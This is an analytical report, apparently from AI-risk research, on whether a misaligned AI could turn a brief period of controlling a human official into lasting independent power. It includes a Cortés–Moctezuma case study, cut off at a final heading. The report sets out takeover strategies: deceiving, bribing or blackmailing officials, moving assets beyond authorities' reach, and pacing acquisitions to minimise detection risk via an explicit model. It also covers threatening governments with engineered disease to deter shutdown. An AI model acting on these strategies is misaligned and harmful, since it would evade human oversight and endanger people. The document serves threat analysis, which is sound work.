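# Whether a brief window of puppet control suffices for an AI to build independent power

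## The objection that puppet rule is fragile, and the reply

A puppet is a ruler or official who keeps his title while another party decides what he orders. Writers on AI risk describe puppet rule as one way an AI system with no body, army or legal standing might govern. The system would decide, a president or general would sign, and everyone below him would carry out the order as usual. Some argue that such power is fragile because it lasts only while subordinates obey the captured official, and people who discovered the arrangement could end it quickly. Others reply that the fragility hardly matters because the AI needs the official only until it has obtained something it can keep, such as computing power, money, hardware or allies.

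Neither the objection nor the reply has a single standard statement. The objection has to be pieced together from old political theory and the work of sceptics about AI takeover, most of whom were not discussing puppet rule. The reply comes from writers on AI risk who list capturing leaders as one of several methods.

### Misaligned AI, takeover and the control of officials

An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The argument about puppets assumes a misaligned AI that seeks power to further its goals. Whether advanced systems will be misaligned is a separate dispute.

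"Takeover" has no settled meaning. Holden Karnofsky set a high bar in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), where AI systems defeat humanity when they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, finds the word confusing and notes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AI systems might keep robust control of the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks. Here, takeover means that AI systems hold power that people can no longer take back. Puppet rule alone does not meet this definition, because people could still take the power back if they stopped obeying.

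A system that only sends and receives data can still give instructions. Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a powerful AI as having every interface available to a person who works remotely, which includes directing people and ordering materials. To control an official, it might deceive him with false briefings, send out fake orders in his name, bribe him with money or with technology that his rivals lack, or blackmail or threaten him. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman suggested that an AI with deep access to computer networks could learn where individual leaders are and threaten their lives. An official might also come to depend on the AI's advice. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, imagined a war in which the human faction with AI advisers wins and the advisers "somehow" end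 up as the de facto rulers, but that "somehow" leaves out the step that most needs explaining.

Deception, blackmail, bribery and good advice would probably fail in different ways as means of controlling an official. Deception ends when the official or his staff find out. A blackmailed official knows who controls him and can confess or resign if he accepts the consequences. A bribe works as long as he expects another payment. If he relies on the AI because its advice is good, there is no secret to expose, so that arrangement could last longest, but he remains free to ignore the advice.

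*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares an AI on a server with crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. The comparison is fair in that someone confined can still command others, but an AI would have to acquire the kind of organisation that the bosses already had when they were imprisoned.

Kokotajlo, who says he is no historian, briefly recounts the best-known precedent in this literature, the Spanish hold over the Aztec emperor Moctezuma. In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, reached the capital, Tenochtitlan, took Moctezuma hostage and ruled the city through him. In the summer of 1520 the inhabitants rebelled, Moctezuma died, and the Spaniards fought their way out at night with heavy losses. In 1521 they returned with about 1,000 Spanish troops and at least 80,000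 allied native warriors, and took the city.

The uprising of 1520 suggests that puppet rule is fragile, but the Spanish still completed their conquest a year later. If the months of holding Moctezuma contributed to that conquest, this suggests that the fragility is unimportant.

### Why captured authority might collapse

In his eighteenth-century essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, David Hume asked why the many submit so easily to the few. He reasoned that the governed always have the greater force, so rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". He applied this even to military despots, arguing that a Roman emperor could force his unarmed subjects to obey but had to lead his own guards through their beliefs.

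Hume also argued that tyrants cannot rule by fear alone. One man's physical strength does not reach far, so people fear him because they believe in his authority or presume that others do. An AI behind a puppet would be in a weaker position than Hume's tyrant, since it would lack even one man's strength.

People's expectations about what others will do can form very fast. On the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson described a typical military coup, in which a senior general sends battalions to seize important buildings, intimidates possible opponents and declares victory over the radio. Everyone notices that nobody is really opposing him, and the declaration becomes more and more credible. The process can presumably also happen in reverse. Once a few units openly refuse an order, the rest have less reason to comply with the next one.

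Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), applied the objection most directly to AI. Without human cooperation, he wrote, a power-seeking AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". It would have to build the processors it runs on, the infrastructure that supplies it and the machinery that connects it to the world. Pinker's low estimate of the AI of his day now looks wrong, but his argument does not depend on it, because a much more capable program would still need electricity. Mueller, a scholar at Georgia Tech, similarly argues in TUN's *Georgia Tech Scholar* that large-scale action requires robots, factories, energy and communication networks, and some means of maintaining and expanding them, which a model in a data centre cannot supply by itself.

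Put together, the objection has four steps:

1. The AI has no force of its own.
2. Its orders take effect because subordinates believe that they come from the official, and because each expects his colleagues to comply.
3. Exposure destroys the belief, and open refusal destroys the expectation.
4. The AI is then once more a program on machines that people can switch off.

The objection depends heavily on the third step. Subordinates may never find out, or may carry on anyway because they benefit from the arrangement. A captor also doesn't need everyone's cooperation. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how small groups could use AI to seize power, notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions.

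Automation could undermine the first step too. Hume could assume that the governed hold the force because every soldier and tax collector was a person with opinions. In a newsletter post on the same work, Forethought warns that a regime able to replace people with AI workers might make strikes and civil disobedience less effective, and could even do without its own loyal supporters. In a heavily automated state, few people could bring the ruler down by refusing to cooperate. The objection is therefore strongest against an AI that captures a government still run by people, which is also the case where the AI would most need a puppet.

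### What the reply claims

Pinker wrote that an AI could not build what it needs unless its human victims worked to give it control of much of the engineered world. He plainly thought this far-fetched, but under a captured government, people would do that kind of work without knowing they were doing it for an AI.

The reply starts from this fragility. Shulman told Patel that people could still physically destroy an AI's servers until it had something robust and independent of them, or had control of human society. Karnofsky came closest to describing the whole sequence in one of his scenarios on Cold Takes. AI systems deceive people long enough to recruit key allies, then threaten and control people in powerful positions until they command solid military resources, which they use to establish a "headquarters" safe from shutdown. Control over officials is temporary in that plan, but neither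 he nor Shulman said how long it would have to last.

A few definitions make the claim easier to test. Captured authority is the power to make people obey orders because they come, or seem to come, from a legitimate ruler or official whom someone else controls. The window is the time between gaining captured authority and losing it. Conversion means using captured authority to obtain something that does not depend on it. Retention is the share of those gains that the AI still holds after it has lost the authority and others have tried to take everything back.

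Suppose an AI controls a finance minister for a window of six weeks. It has him move public money into accounts it can access and sign over four data centres to a company its allies run. Then an aide exposes the scheme. The new minister recovers nine tenths of the money, and police seize three of the data centres. The AI retains a tenth of the money and a quarter of the data centres.

We cannot tell from those shares alone whether the AI succeeded. One surviving data centre can hold a complete copy of the AI's software, so the AI could try again from there, whereas a tenth of an army could not normally make a second attempt.

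The goal of conversion is independent power, meaning resources and support that let an actor keep operating and growing against the will of the authorities it once used. An AI that used a puppet's office to acquire property might not meet this demanding standard, because ownership, like office, depends on what people believe. Hume counted the belief in a right to property, along with the belief in a right to power, among the opinions on which government rests. The company in the example keeps its last data centre only while courts, police and the electricity supplier respect its title, and a government that has just discovered a puppet in its finance ministry has good reason not to respect it.

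### Four degrees of independence

Writers on both sides tend to speak of independence as if an AI either had it or lacked it. It comes in degrees, and four are worth separating:

1. Rented or stolen machines. Copies of the AI run on servers that other people own, which it rents under a false identity or through human helpers, or breaks into.
2. Owned facilities. The AI, or people acting for it, own the buildings and the chips, but human staff still run, supply and repair them.
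3. Armed protection. A state or an armed faction defends the AI's facilities against anyone who wants to close them.
4. Self-sufficiency. The AI systems and their machines could maintain and multiply themselves if all humans died.

Whether a brief window suffices depends on which of these the AI is after.

A puppet's authority does rather little to help an AI rent or steal machines. Karnofsky points out on Cold Takes that customers can rent server time without appearing in person, and that an AI's operation might look from outside like a group of people running trading strategies. If an AI can do this, a window of days may be enough, and it may not need a puppet. Keeping the machines is harder, because a hosting company can close an account the moment it learns who is behind it. The AI therefore survives only by staying hidden or by finding new machines faster than it loses old ones.

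An official is far more useful for acquiring facilities, because he can issue permits, release funds and decide who gets scarce equipment. But it is much easier to transfer a facility by decree than to create one. A minister can hand over an existing data centre in an afternoon, but its former owners will want it back as soon as he falls. Building a new one avoids that problem, but construction may well take longer than the window lasts. Karnofsky suggests that an AI's headquarters could avoid attention if it were registered as ordinary human property. That seems less likely if an exposed puppet signed the papers, since investigators would begin with whatever he signed.

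Exposure is less dangerous to an AI that has armed protection. A puppet's subordinates obey because they do not know who is in charge, but an ally can know and still cooperate for his own reasons. The native peoples who joined Cortés in 1521 knew that Moctezuma was not commanding them. Shulman suggested that states lagging behind in AI might provide server farms in return for advanced technology; Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough. If such a bargain held, police and courts in other countries could no longer close the facilities, and their governments would have to consider force. The AI would still depend on people, since its protector could change his mind or lose power, and his soldiers might disagree with him. For this degree of independence, the window of puppet control would have to last until the AI had found a partner with a reason to keep cooperating after exposure.

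Self-sufficiency is a much larger undertaking. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines a self-sufficient population of AI systems as one that can survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. The full post on Planned Obsolescence lists some of what this involves with hardware like today's: robots to maintain the power supply and buildings, mines for high-purity quartz, silicon wafer manufacturing, lithography machines to etch the wafers into chips, and new power stations. The AI systems would need the robots and factories in place as well as the skill to do all this.

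Cotra thinks that AI systems could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building the infrastructure they need. A captured government would be an obvious way to do this, but even a government could not build a chip industry in six weeks. A short window would be enough only if people had already automated most of that industry for their own purposes and the AI just had to take control of it. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how near the world is to that point. She expects self-sufficient AI fairly soon, while he believes that it may never come.

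In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three degrees of self-sufficiency. Machines are "adequate" in a sector when they can just barely produce something there with no human labour. They reach "parity" when removing the AI systems would slow the sector more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output. An AI industry that was merely adequate would outlive humanity by her test, but a living and hostile humanity could outproduce it many times over, or bomb it. Her test assumes that people have vanished, whereas after puppet rule ends they are still there and want their property back. Passing the test therefore doesn't guarantee that an AI would win, and an AI that failed it could still hold on with a well-armed ally's protection.

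An AI would not have to finish building its independence while the puppet was in office. Karnofsky expects a headquarters to grow as the systems in it earn money, buy more computing power and build factories, without further help from captured officials. If that is right, a short window might matter a great deal even if it yielded only some rented servers and a few loyal helpers. But most of the growth would then happen after exposure, while governments were searching for the AI.

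## How long control must last: the reasoning step by step

Growth after exposure comes last in a sequence, and an AI could fail at any point before it. An official's order first has to become something that the AI can hold and use without him. There are five steps:

1. Subordinates obey the order.
2. Their obedience yields an asset, such as money, chips or a working data centre.
3. The asset leaves the reach of the authorities who supplied it.
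4. It survives what those authorities do once they learn the truth.
5. What survives is enough for the AI to go on growing.

The window has to last until the third step is complete. After that the AI no longer needs the official, although it may still lose everything. So anyone who says a brief window is enough has to show that the first three steps can happen quickly and that the last two would then turn out in the AI's favor.

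Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call for a separate argument for each link in a chain of this kind, because evidence for one link does not support the rest. For example, proof that an AI can get a minister's signature is not evidence that it can keep what he signs over to it. They also warn that blocking one pathway leaves others open. An AI that could not profit from a puppet might still steal money without one.

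If each step had an 80% chance of success once the steps before it had succeeded, the whole sequence would succeed about 33% of the time. This calculation can underestimate the AI's chances, because it could issue a hundred orders and need only a few to be carried out. But each failed order gives somebody a reason to look more closely at the next one.

The sequence also skips a hard part, which is getting the official under control. Shulman told Patel that misaligned AI systems planning a takeover would be in an "astonishingly difficult" position, because training would constantly push them to produce whatever human evaluators rated highly. They would even have to write convincing plans for suppressing a robot rebellion.

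### How each step can fail

Subordinates can defeat an order without refusing it. They can ask for it in writing, send it to the lawyers or wait for someone senior to come back from leave. Large payments often need approval from people the AI does not control. An order will meet less resistance if it resembles something the official might have wanted anyway, but that limits what the AI can ask for.

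Even willing subordinates may have nothing to hand over for a long time. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this criticism of Karnofsky's essay, arguing that new physical products go through several designs, need components that may be hard to get, and then face trials and regulators. It also doubts that an organisation could quickly absorb a million capable new workers, since someone would have to divide up the work and decide who reports to whom, though it allows that more powerful AI systems might supervise the others. A captured official could waive regulatory approval, but he could not make the components arrive sooner. In the early months the AI might hold little more than a signed contract, which the next government can cancel.

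Some assets can leave the authorities' reach more easily than others. A data centre stays where it is whoever owns it, and money in a domestic bank remains subject to domestic courts, but software can leave almost at once. When Patel suggested that a very large model would be difficult to hide, Shulman answered that storage is cheap, but he accepted that running the model is harder. The leading chips of 2023 had 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory, so Shulman's example of an 80-terabyte model would need between 500 and 1,000 of them just to hold it. Distillation, or training a smaller model to reproduce much of what a larger one can do, would reduce that number, but some abilities would be lost. An AI could therefore move a copy of itself out of the authorities' reach in a single transfer and still lack the hardware to run it.

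Investigators can then freeze accounts, cut off a building's electricity or ask another country to make arrests, and a sufficiently frightened government could bomb the site. Some sites would be much harder to retake than others. The forum post suggests that states racing to develop AI might build research centres with their own power supply and missile defences, and that these would make obvious headquarters for a rogue AI. But the guards there would work for the state, so the AI could hold the site only if they sided with it after learning whose orders they had been following.

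The last step depends on how much computing power the AI has. Karnofsky estimated on Cold Takes that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. His "virtual economy" of AI workers, at least as big as the human one, depends on having roughly that many copies. An AI left with a few hundred chips would start from a far weaker position.

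The AI's growth would also have to outpace its losses. Shulman described a "seed" of industrial equipment that could rebuild everything else if it made more parts than it lost to decay. If people were hunting the AI, its losses would also include whatever they seized. If its holdings grew by 10% a month and investigators took 5%, they would double in about 14 months. If those rates were reversed, its holdings would halve in about the same time. How much the AI would need therefore depends on how hard people search, and they would presumably search very hard for an AI that had been running their government.

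### Holding off the response with threats and offers

Shulman mainly suggested that an AI could survive the response through deterrence. He told Patel that if an AI could kill most of humanity with an engineered disease, its relationship with governments would be much like that between two nuclear powers, and they might hesitate to destroy its server farms. The AI could then demand that governments leave it alone while it built robot infrastructure able to survive without people, and promise to treat them well afterwards.

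Patel objected that a government should accept even terrible losses rather than lose power to the AI for good. Shulman replied that its leaders would have to weigh certain death now against promises that might be true and that they could not easily check. He said such a threat would deter many countermeasures but would not be enough for a takeover on its own.

Shulman argued that an AI might care little about losing individual copies if some survived with the equipment to rebuild industry, so the fear of mutual destruction would restrain it less than it restrains people. But until it had that equipment, it would depend on human workers for electricity and spare parts, and killing them would destroy its own support. Governments might therefore decide that its threat was a bluff. The threat is most believable from an AI that is already close to independence, but it was supposed to give the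 AI time to get that close.

It is also unclear what the puppet would contribute. An AI that could make such a threat by itself would hardly need a captured official. A period of control might help the AI acquire the means to make the threat, in which case control would have to last as long as that takes.

Offers fit the puppet argument better. Shulman imagined an AI bargaining with states that lag behind in AI. It would give them some technology whose benefits they could check immediately, and point out that a rival might accept the deal if they refused. He thought an allied faction's forces could improve so quickly that attacking the faction would soon be too dangerous. A captured foreign minister could open the negotiations, and the bargain could continue without him.

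The partner's interests might change once the puppet leader fell, though. The AI would then have fewer alternatives, and the partner would know this. The partner could demand better terms, or keep the technology and seize the servers. To guard against that, the AI would want the facilities running before it lost control of the government, which would take longer than reaching an agreement.

Karnofsky's version relies more on people hesitating to attack. He suggested on Cold Takes that an AI headquarters could acquire enough weapons and human allies that people would be reluctant to attack it, as they are with many small countries. People might know that the AI systems there wanted autonomy and had done some unethical things, but not realise how serious the threat was. That misjudgement is plausible if the AI grew quietly through ordinary business, but much less so if people have discovered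 that an AI was giving a minister his orders.

### When the outcome is settled

The AI might not need to own much by the end of the window if people could no longer stop it by then. Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date to watch is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce AI risk can no longer do much about it. That point could come years before any AI system held political control.

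Kokotajlo gave three examples. In the first, a superhuman system is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it and there is no time to persuade other developers not to release their own. In the second, weak AI systems spread through the economy until they make so much money that slowing down becomes politically impossible. In the third, AI is very capable only at persuasion, but it has made politics so tribal that governments cannot take the danger seriously.

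A puppet could help bring about situations like these. An official might use his time in office to abolish inspections and dismiss the people best able to investigate. The AI would gain no property from this, and the next government could reverse all of it. But rebuilding an inspectorate takes time, and the AI would be growing meanwhile. These orders would improve its chances at the fourth of the five steps but give it nothing at the second.

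Such a point is hard to date because it depends on what people are able and willing to do. Police can easily reach a copy of an AI on a server in a friendly country. If the same copy is in a hostile country, it may be reachable only by missile, and some government would have to be willing to fire one. A LessWrong discussion of *ai timelines and points of no return* considers a "soft" point of no return, at which people could still switch the AI systems off but lack the geopolitical will. One participant objected that "no return" is an odd term for this, because will can disappear and come back. The objection is a good one for a puppet, since his exposure might create the missing will. Kokotajlo allowed that people might lose their influence gradually over several years.

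### A simple model of the window

The arguments so far give little idea of how many months the AI would need. The model below is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose that the AI's risk of losing control of the official is the same every month, and that the window lasts 8 months on average. The monthly risk, h, is then 1/8, and the probability that the window lasts at least t months is e^(−t/8). That probability is about 88% for 1 month, 47% for 6 months and 5% for 24 months.

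With these numbers, an AI would probably have time to transfer something that already existed, but not to complete two years of construction.

Risks that build up month by month like this are common in models of AI danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calculates that a catastrophe risk of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which means a probability of about 11%. The probability is slightly lower than the total because a catastrophe can happen only once. The difference grows with larger totals. A total risk of 1 leaves a chance of e^(−1), or about 37%, of avoiding catastrophe.

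### The cost of haste

The reasoning so far leaves out any effect the AI's own behaviour has on how long it keeps control. In practice, an official who signed away ten data centres in a week would attract more attention than one who did so over a year.

Suppose the AI needs A units of some asset, such as data centres of a standard size, and takes x of them a month. Assume also that this pace adds kx² to the monthly risk, so doubling the pace quadruples the added risk. One reason for using the square is that people discover schemes by comparing notes, and the number of pairs who could compare notes grows roughly with the square of the number of people handling strange orders.

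The AI needs A/x months to finish. Its total risk is the monthly risk multiplied by that time:

(h + kx²) × A/x = hA/x + kAx

As the AI speeds up, the first term falls because the AI spends less time exposed, and the second rises because the AI attracts more attention. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, at x = √(h/k), where it equals 2A√(hk).

With h = 0.125, k = 0.02 and A = 10, the best pace is 2.5 units a month for 4 months. The total risk is then 1, and the AI succeeds about 37% of the time. Other paces do worse:

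| Units taken per month | Months needed | Risk from time | Risk from haste | Chance of taking all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 23% |
| 2.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 37% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 29% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 | 12% |

With A = 40, the best pace is still 2.5 units a month, but the job takes 16 months and succeeds only about 2% of the time. With A = 1, the job takes about 12 days and succeeds about 90% of the time.

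### Which assumptions drive the result

The amount needed matters most, because at the best pace each extra unit multiplies the chance of success by about 0.9. So the disagreement over what counts as independence, from a few rented machines to a whole industry, matters more than the exact length of the window. If the window averaged 24 months instead of 8, the chance of taking ten units would rise only from 37% to 56%, and if it averaged 2 months, the chance would still be 14%.

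The square also matters, and it is a guess. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* distinguishes "state hazard", which builds up with each month that a model of a given capability is in use, from "step hazard", which comes with each gain in capability. If the danger in acquiring data centres were like step hazard, each transfer would carry a fixed risk however quickly the next one followed, and the AI would gain nothing by slowing down. Suppose each unit carried a risk of 0.05, the same as the risk that haste adds per unit at the best pace above. The chance of getting all ten would then approach 61% as the AI went faster.

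A crisis might also make haste look normal, as when officials sign large contracts quickly during a war. If the added risk from haste were a tenth as large, the AI's best chance of taking ten units would be about 73%, and it would need less than six weeks.

Physical limits could instead slow the AI down. If chip deliveries or construction held it to half a unit a month, ten units would take 20 months. That pace would draw no extra suspicion, but the AI's official would probably not last that long, so it would succeed only about 7% of the time.

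The constant monthly risk is another simplification. Risk might rise as more people noticed odd decisions, or fall as the AI replaced awkward staff. Captured officials would also differ in how long they lasted. Suppose half lasted 2 months on average and the other half 14. The overall average would still be 8 months, but the chance of lasting one month would drop from 88% to 77%, while the chance of lasting two years would rise from 5% to 9%. An AI still in control after several months would have reason to think it had one of the safer officials, and could attempt more ambitious plans.

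Finally, these percentages count an attempt as a failure if the AI falls even one unit short. An AI aiming for 40 units would almost never get them all, but at the best pace it would take nearly ten on average before losing control. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the AI can do with ten units.

### Why retention has to be multiplied in

All these figures stop at the moment when the AI loses its official, before anyone has tried to recover what it took.

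If the AI needs ten units at the end, it has to begin by taking more. With a retention of one quarter it needs 40, and its chance of success falls from 37% to 2% even though nothing about the window has changed. The following table gives the result for other shares, always at the best pace:

| Share retained | Units to take in order to keep 10 | Months needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
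| All | 10 | 4 | 37% |
| Half | 20 | 8 | 14% |
| A quarter | 40 | 16 | 2% |
| A tenth | 100 | 40 | less than 0.01% |

The calculation assumes that the authorities recover a predictable fraction of what the AI takes. They might instead find everything or nothing, for example because all the transfers went through one company, and then taking more would not protect the AI from losing it all. If the chance that nobody traced the company were one in four, an AI that needed ten units would succeed about 9% of the time (a quarter of 37%).

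Retention probably also depends on how fast the AI takes assets. Those it takes early can change hands again before anyone looks for them, which makes them harder to trace than those it takes in the final week. If so, the best pace would be slower than 2.5 units a month, or the AI would do best to take the most important assets first and transfer them again while its official was still in office.

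Software is the main exception to this arithmetic, since one surviving copy is enough for another attempt. The AI still needs machines to run it on, and the table applies to those.

### Rivals and premature attempts

The model lets the AI choose its pace and starting date, but rivals could take that choice away. Shulman told Patel that some AI systems might prefer to act early because newer ones would otherwise replace them, or because people might discover them while they waited. A group of AI systems might also see that the first to seize some poorly guarded data centres would gain an advantage over the rest. Seizing them would start a conflict with people, perhaps before the AI that did so was strong enough to win.

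People could add to the pressure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a security dilemma in which humans fear that AI will gain the upper hand and AI expects humans to shut it down. Each side might then have an incentive to strike first, even though both would prefer to cooperate.

In the model, a rival is one more way for the attempt to end. If a rival were as likely as exposure to stop the AI in any month, h would double to 0.25. The best pace for taking ten units would rise to about 3.5 a month, and the chance of success would fall from 37% to 24%. An AI that expected to be replaced soon might still accept those odds, or much worse ones, because waiting would leave it with nothing. Failed attempts could therefore come before successful ones, giving people a chance to learn from the failures.

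A more patient AI might not need a puppet. Shulman thought that people who did not know their AI systems were hostile would keep building factories, robots and automated weapons for their own reasons. The takeover would then consist of the military ignoring an order. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* describes the pressure on states to build these things, since whoever first built a robot economy run by superintelligent AI would gain enormous economic and military advantages. An AI that could wait for that would have little reason to risk exposure by capturing an official. The AI systems most likely to try puppet rule may therefore be the ones in a hurry, which would also have the least time to turn it into lasting power.

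## Mexico, 1519–1521: what the Spanish gained by holding Moctezuma

Hernán Cortés was also in a hurry. He had sailed from Cuba as a subordinate of its governor, Diego Velázquez, but then reported directly to the king of Spain, Charles V, and he needed a success large enough to excuse this before Velázquez caught up with him. He got his chance by capturing Moctezuma, the ruler of the Mexica, the people who dominated the Aztec empire. The Spaniards held Moctezuma for months, and in 1521 they took the empire with the help of information and allies they had gained. We know roughly when they gained each of these and what they still had after the Mexica drove them out, so we can test whether they owed them to holding Moctezuma.

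Most of the dates and quantities come from Cortés, who had reasons to exaggerate. *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V* is dated 30 October 1520, four months after he lost Tenochtitlan. He would look much better to the king if he had governed Mexico peacefully until a rival interfered than if he had outstayed his welcome. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, one of Cortés's soldiers, wrote his memoirs decades later as an old man in Guatemala. The fullest Mexica account is in the Florentine Codex, which the friar Bernardino de Sahagún and his Mexica students compiled between about 1540 and 1585.

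### From the landing to the fall of the city

Elliott (1986), in *Cortés, Velázquez and Charles V*, dates Cortés's landing to 22 April 1519. Cortés founded the town of Vera Cruz and stranded his ships so that his men could not desert. On 16 August he set out inland from the allied city of Cempoala with 15 horsemen and 300 foot soldiers. On the way he fought Tlaxcala, an independent state at war with Moctezuma, then made peace with it. He entered Tenochtitlan on 8 November and, by his own account, moved Moctezuma into the Spanish quarters six days later.

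In early May 1520 Cortés heard that eighteen ships had reached the coast. Velázquez had sent Pánfilo de Narváez with 800 foot soldiers and 80 horses to remove him. Cortés marched to the coast, captured Narváez in a night attack and took over his army. Meanwhile Pedro de Alvarado, whom Cortés had left in charge of the capital, massacred Mexica at its main temple, the Templo Mayor, and the city revolted. Cortés returned on 24 June, and the Mexica attacked in force the next day. *Rendición, convivencia y muerte en Tenochtitlán* (Molina Villeta, 2024) dates Moctezuma's death to 29 June. The Spaniards fled on the night of 30 June.

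On 7 July 1520 the Spanish defeated a Mexica army at Otumba. They recovered in Tlaxcala, gathered more allies, built a fleet and besieged Tenochtitlan, whose last ruler, Cuauhtémoc, surrendered in August 1521.

If Cortés dated the seizure correctly, he controlled Moctezuma for about six and a half months, until the uprising at the end of May 1520. Tenochtitlan fell more than thirteen months after the Spanish fled it.

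### Orders under Moctezuma's seal

Cortés told the Spanish king that he had seized Moctezuma because Moctezuma could have destroyed the Spaniards whenever they annoyed him, and because his subject provinces would be easier to control with him in custody. The pretext was a clash near the coast, where a lord named Qualpopoca had killed two Spaniards.

According to extracts from Díaz's memoirs in Oregon State University's *The Spanish Conquest of Mexico*, Cortés went to the palace with five armed officers and two interpreters and told Moctezuma that he would die if he called out to his attendants. They argued for more than half an hour. Díaz writes that Marina, the Indigenous woman who interpreted for Cortés, then advised Moctezuma to go quietly, because otherwise the Spaniards would kill him where he stood.

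Moctezuma had meanwhile taken off a seal that he wore on his arm and used only for his most important orders. Messengers carried it to the coast, 60 or 70 leagues away (a league is about an hour's walk), and returned 15 or 20 days later with Qualpopoca, his sons and fifteen other men of rank. This is a clear example of captured authority, since people obeyed whoever carried the seal. Cortés burned the prisoners in a public square, and just before they died they told him that Moctezuma had ordered them to attack the Spaniards. Other governors could reasonably infer that answering Moctezuma's summons had become dangerous.

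Moctezuma's captivity was public from the start. Barefoot, weeping nobles carried him to the Spanish quarters on a litter, and Cortés publicly announced that everyone should go on obeying Moctezuma. If they did so for half a year, as Cortés claimed, exposure does not always end a puppet's authority at once. The Mexica may have feared for Moctezuma's life, or not known how to act without him.

### What the Spaniards already had

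Cortés formed the alliance with Tlaxcala before he seized Moctezuma, and Moctezuma's orders played no part in it. He won it by burning towns and beating back repeated attacks until Xicotencatl, the Tlaxcalan commander, came with about fifty leading men to submit. Xicotencatl said that Moctezuma's lands surrounded his people and left them without salt or cotton, and that they had preferred this to obeying anyone. They submitted to Cortés because they could not defeat him, and gained a strong ally against their oldest enemy.

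Cortés understood how divided the country was before he saw Tenochtitlan. Moctezuma's envoys stayed with him during the war against Tlaxcala and warned him that the Tlaxcalans would betray him, while the Tlaxcalans warned him about the envoys. He wrote that their quarrel pleased him because it would make both sides easier to subdue, so he thanked each privately and let each think he trusted it more.

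Cortés also already had his interpreter, Marina. *Letter, Hernán Cortés*, a separately translated extract, describes how a local woman spoke to her at Cholula, a city on the road to the capital, when he was already worried about his reception. Some historians credit Marina with saving the Spaniards from an ambush there. Whatever happened at Cholula, the Spaniards had someone who could question people and report back weeks before they held Moctezuma.

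The Totonacs of Cempoala, who had resented paying tribute to Moctezuma, were Cortés's first allies. He told the king that they had fifty towns and 50,000 warriors and had stayed loyal since joining him. Later in the same letter he admitted that they had joined Narváez when he landed with a bigger army. A messenger summed up their attitude as "long live the victorious". Allies whom Cortés had won without a puppet could evidently desert him too, but the Totonacs came back when he beat Narváez, and the Tlaxcalans were still with him four months after the Spanish fled Tenochtitlan.

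### What the captivity added

Gold was the largest gain. After Moctezuma's lords had formally accepted the Spanish king, Cortés asked for contributions, and Moctezuma sent his own officials with small parties of Spaniards to provinces up to a hundred leagues away. The king's fifth of the melted gold came to 32,400 pesos, so the total was about 162,000. Cortés also set aside for the king jewels, featherwork and other objects that he valued at more than 100,000 ducats.

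In the Florentine Codex's rougher version of the same episode, Spaniards crowded around Moctezuma and gripped him while he led them to the state storehouse and then to the one holding his personal treasure. They tore the gold off shields and ornaments, burned what was left and cast the metal into bricks. In both accounts, his presence gave the Spanish access to stores that would have been hard to enter by force.

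The Spanish quickly used Moctezuma's authority to acquire treasure, but they kept little of it. Historians generally think they lost most of it on the night they fled. They had taken it from Moctezuma's storehouses but had never moved it out of his city, and Cortés knew the danger. In May he wrote to Narváez that he dared not leave the capital in case its people rebelled and he lost the gold along with the city.

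Information was easier to keep, because the men who gathered it could remember it even after Cortés lost his papers in the disaster of June 1520. Moctezuma sent guides with pairs of Spaniards to see where his gold came from, and they brought back samples from rivers in several provinces. When Cortés asked about harbours, Moctezuma's painters produced a chart of the coast on cloth by the next day. Ten Spaniards, some of them pilots, followed the shore for more than sixty leagues and found a usable river at Coatzacoalcos. It was two and a half fathoms deep at the entrance and at least five fathoms deep in the channel for twelve leagues inland.

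This information helped little in the war that followed, because besieging a city in a lake did not require knowing which distant rivers held gold. Cortés sent 150 men to found a town at Coatzacoalcos, but he called them back when Narváez landed. After defeating Narváez he sent 200 more, then had to recall them too because Tenochtitlan was in revolt.

The same journeys also won the Spaniards some new friends among rulers who opposed the Mexica. One party of guides reached the territory of Coatelicamar, a mountain ruler who did not obey Moctezuma. He agreed to admit the Spaniards but not Moctezuma's men. The guides warned the Spaniards that he would kill them if they went alone. They went anyway, and he showed them seven or eight mines and offered his allegiance to their king. Tuchintecla, the ruler at Coatzacoalcos, also offered his friendship on condition that no Mexica entered his land.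 Moctezuma's authority had taken the Spaniards to both frontiers, but it was a handicap beyond them. These rulers wanted Cortés as an ally against the Mexica, as the Tlaxcalans had.

Moctezuma set up a farm for the Spanish king in Malinaltebeque, one of the gold provinces. Within two months his people had planted maize, beans and 2,000 cacao trees, built four houses, and brought in 1,500 fowls and 500 geese. Spaniards who saw the farm valued the improvements at 20,000 pesos. An obedient administration could build this much in two months with ordinary farming skills, but the farm was seventy leagues away and could not help the Spanish army when it was trapped in the capital.

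### The seizure of Cacama

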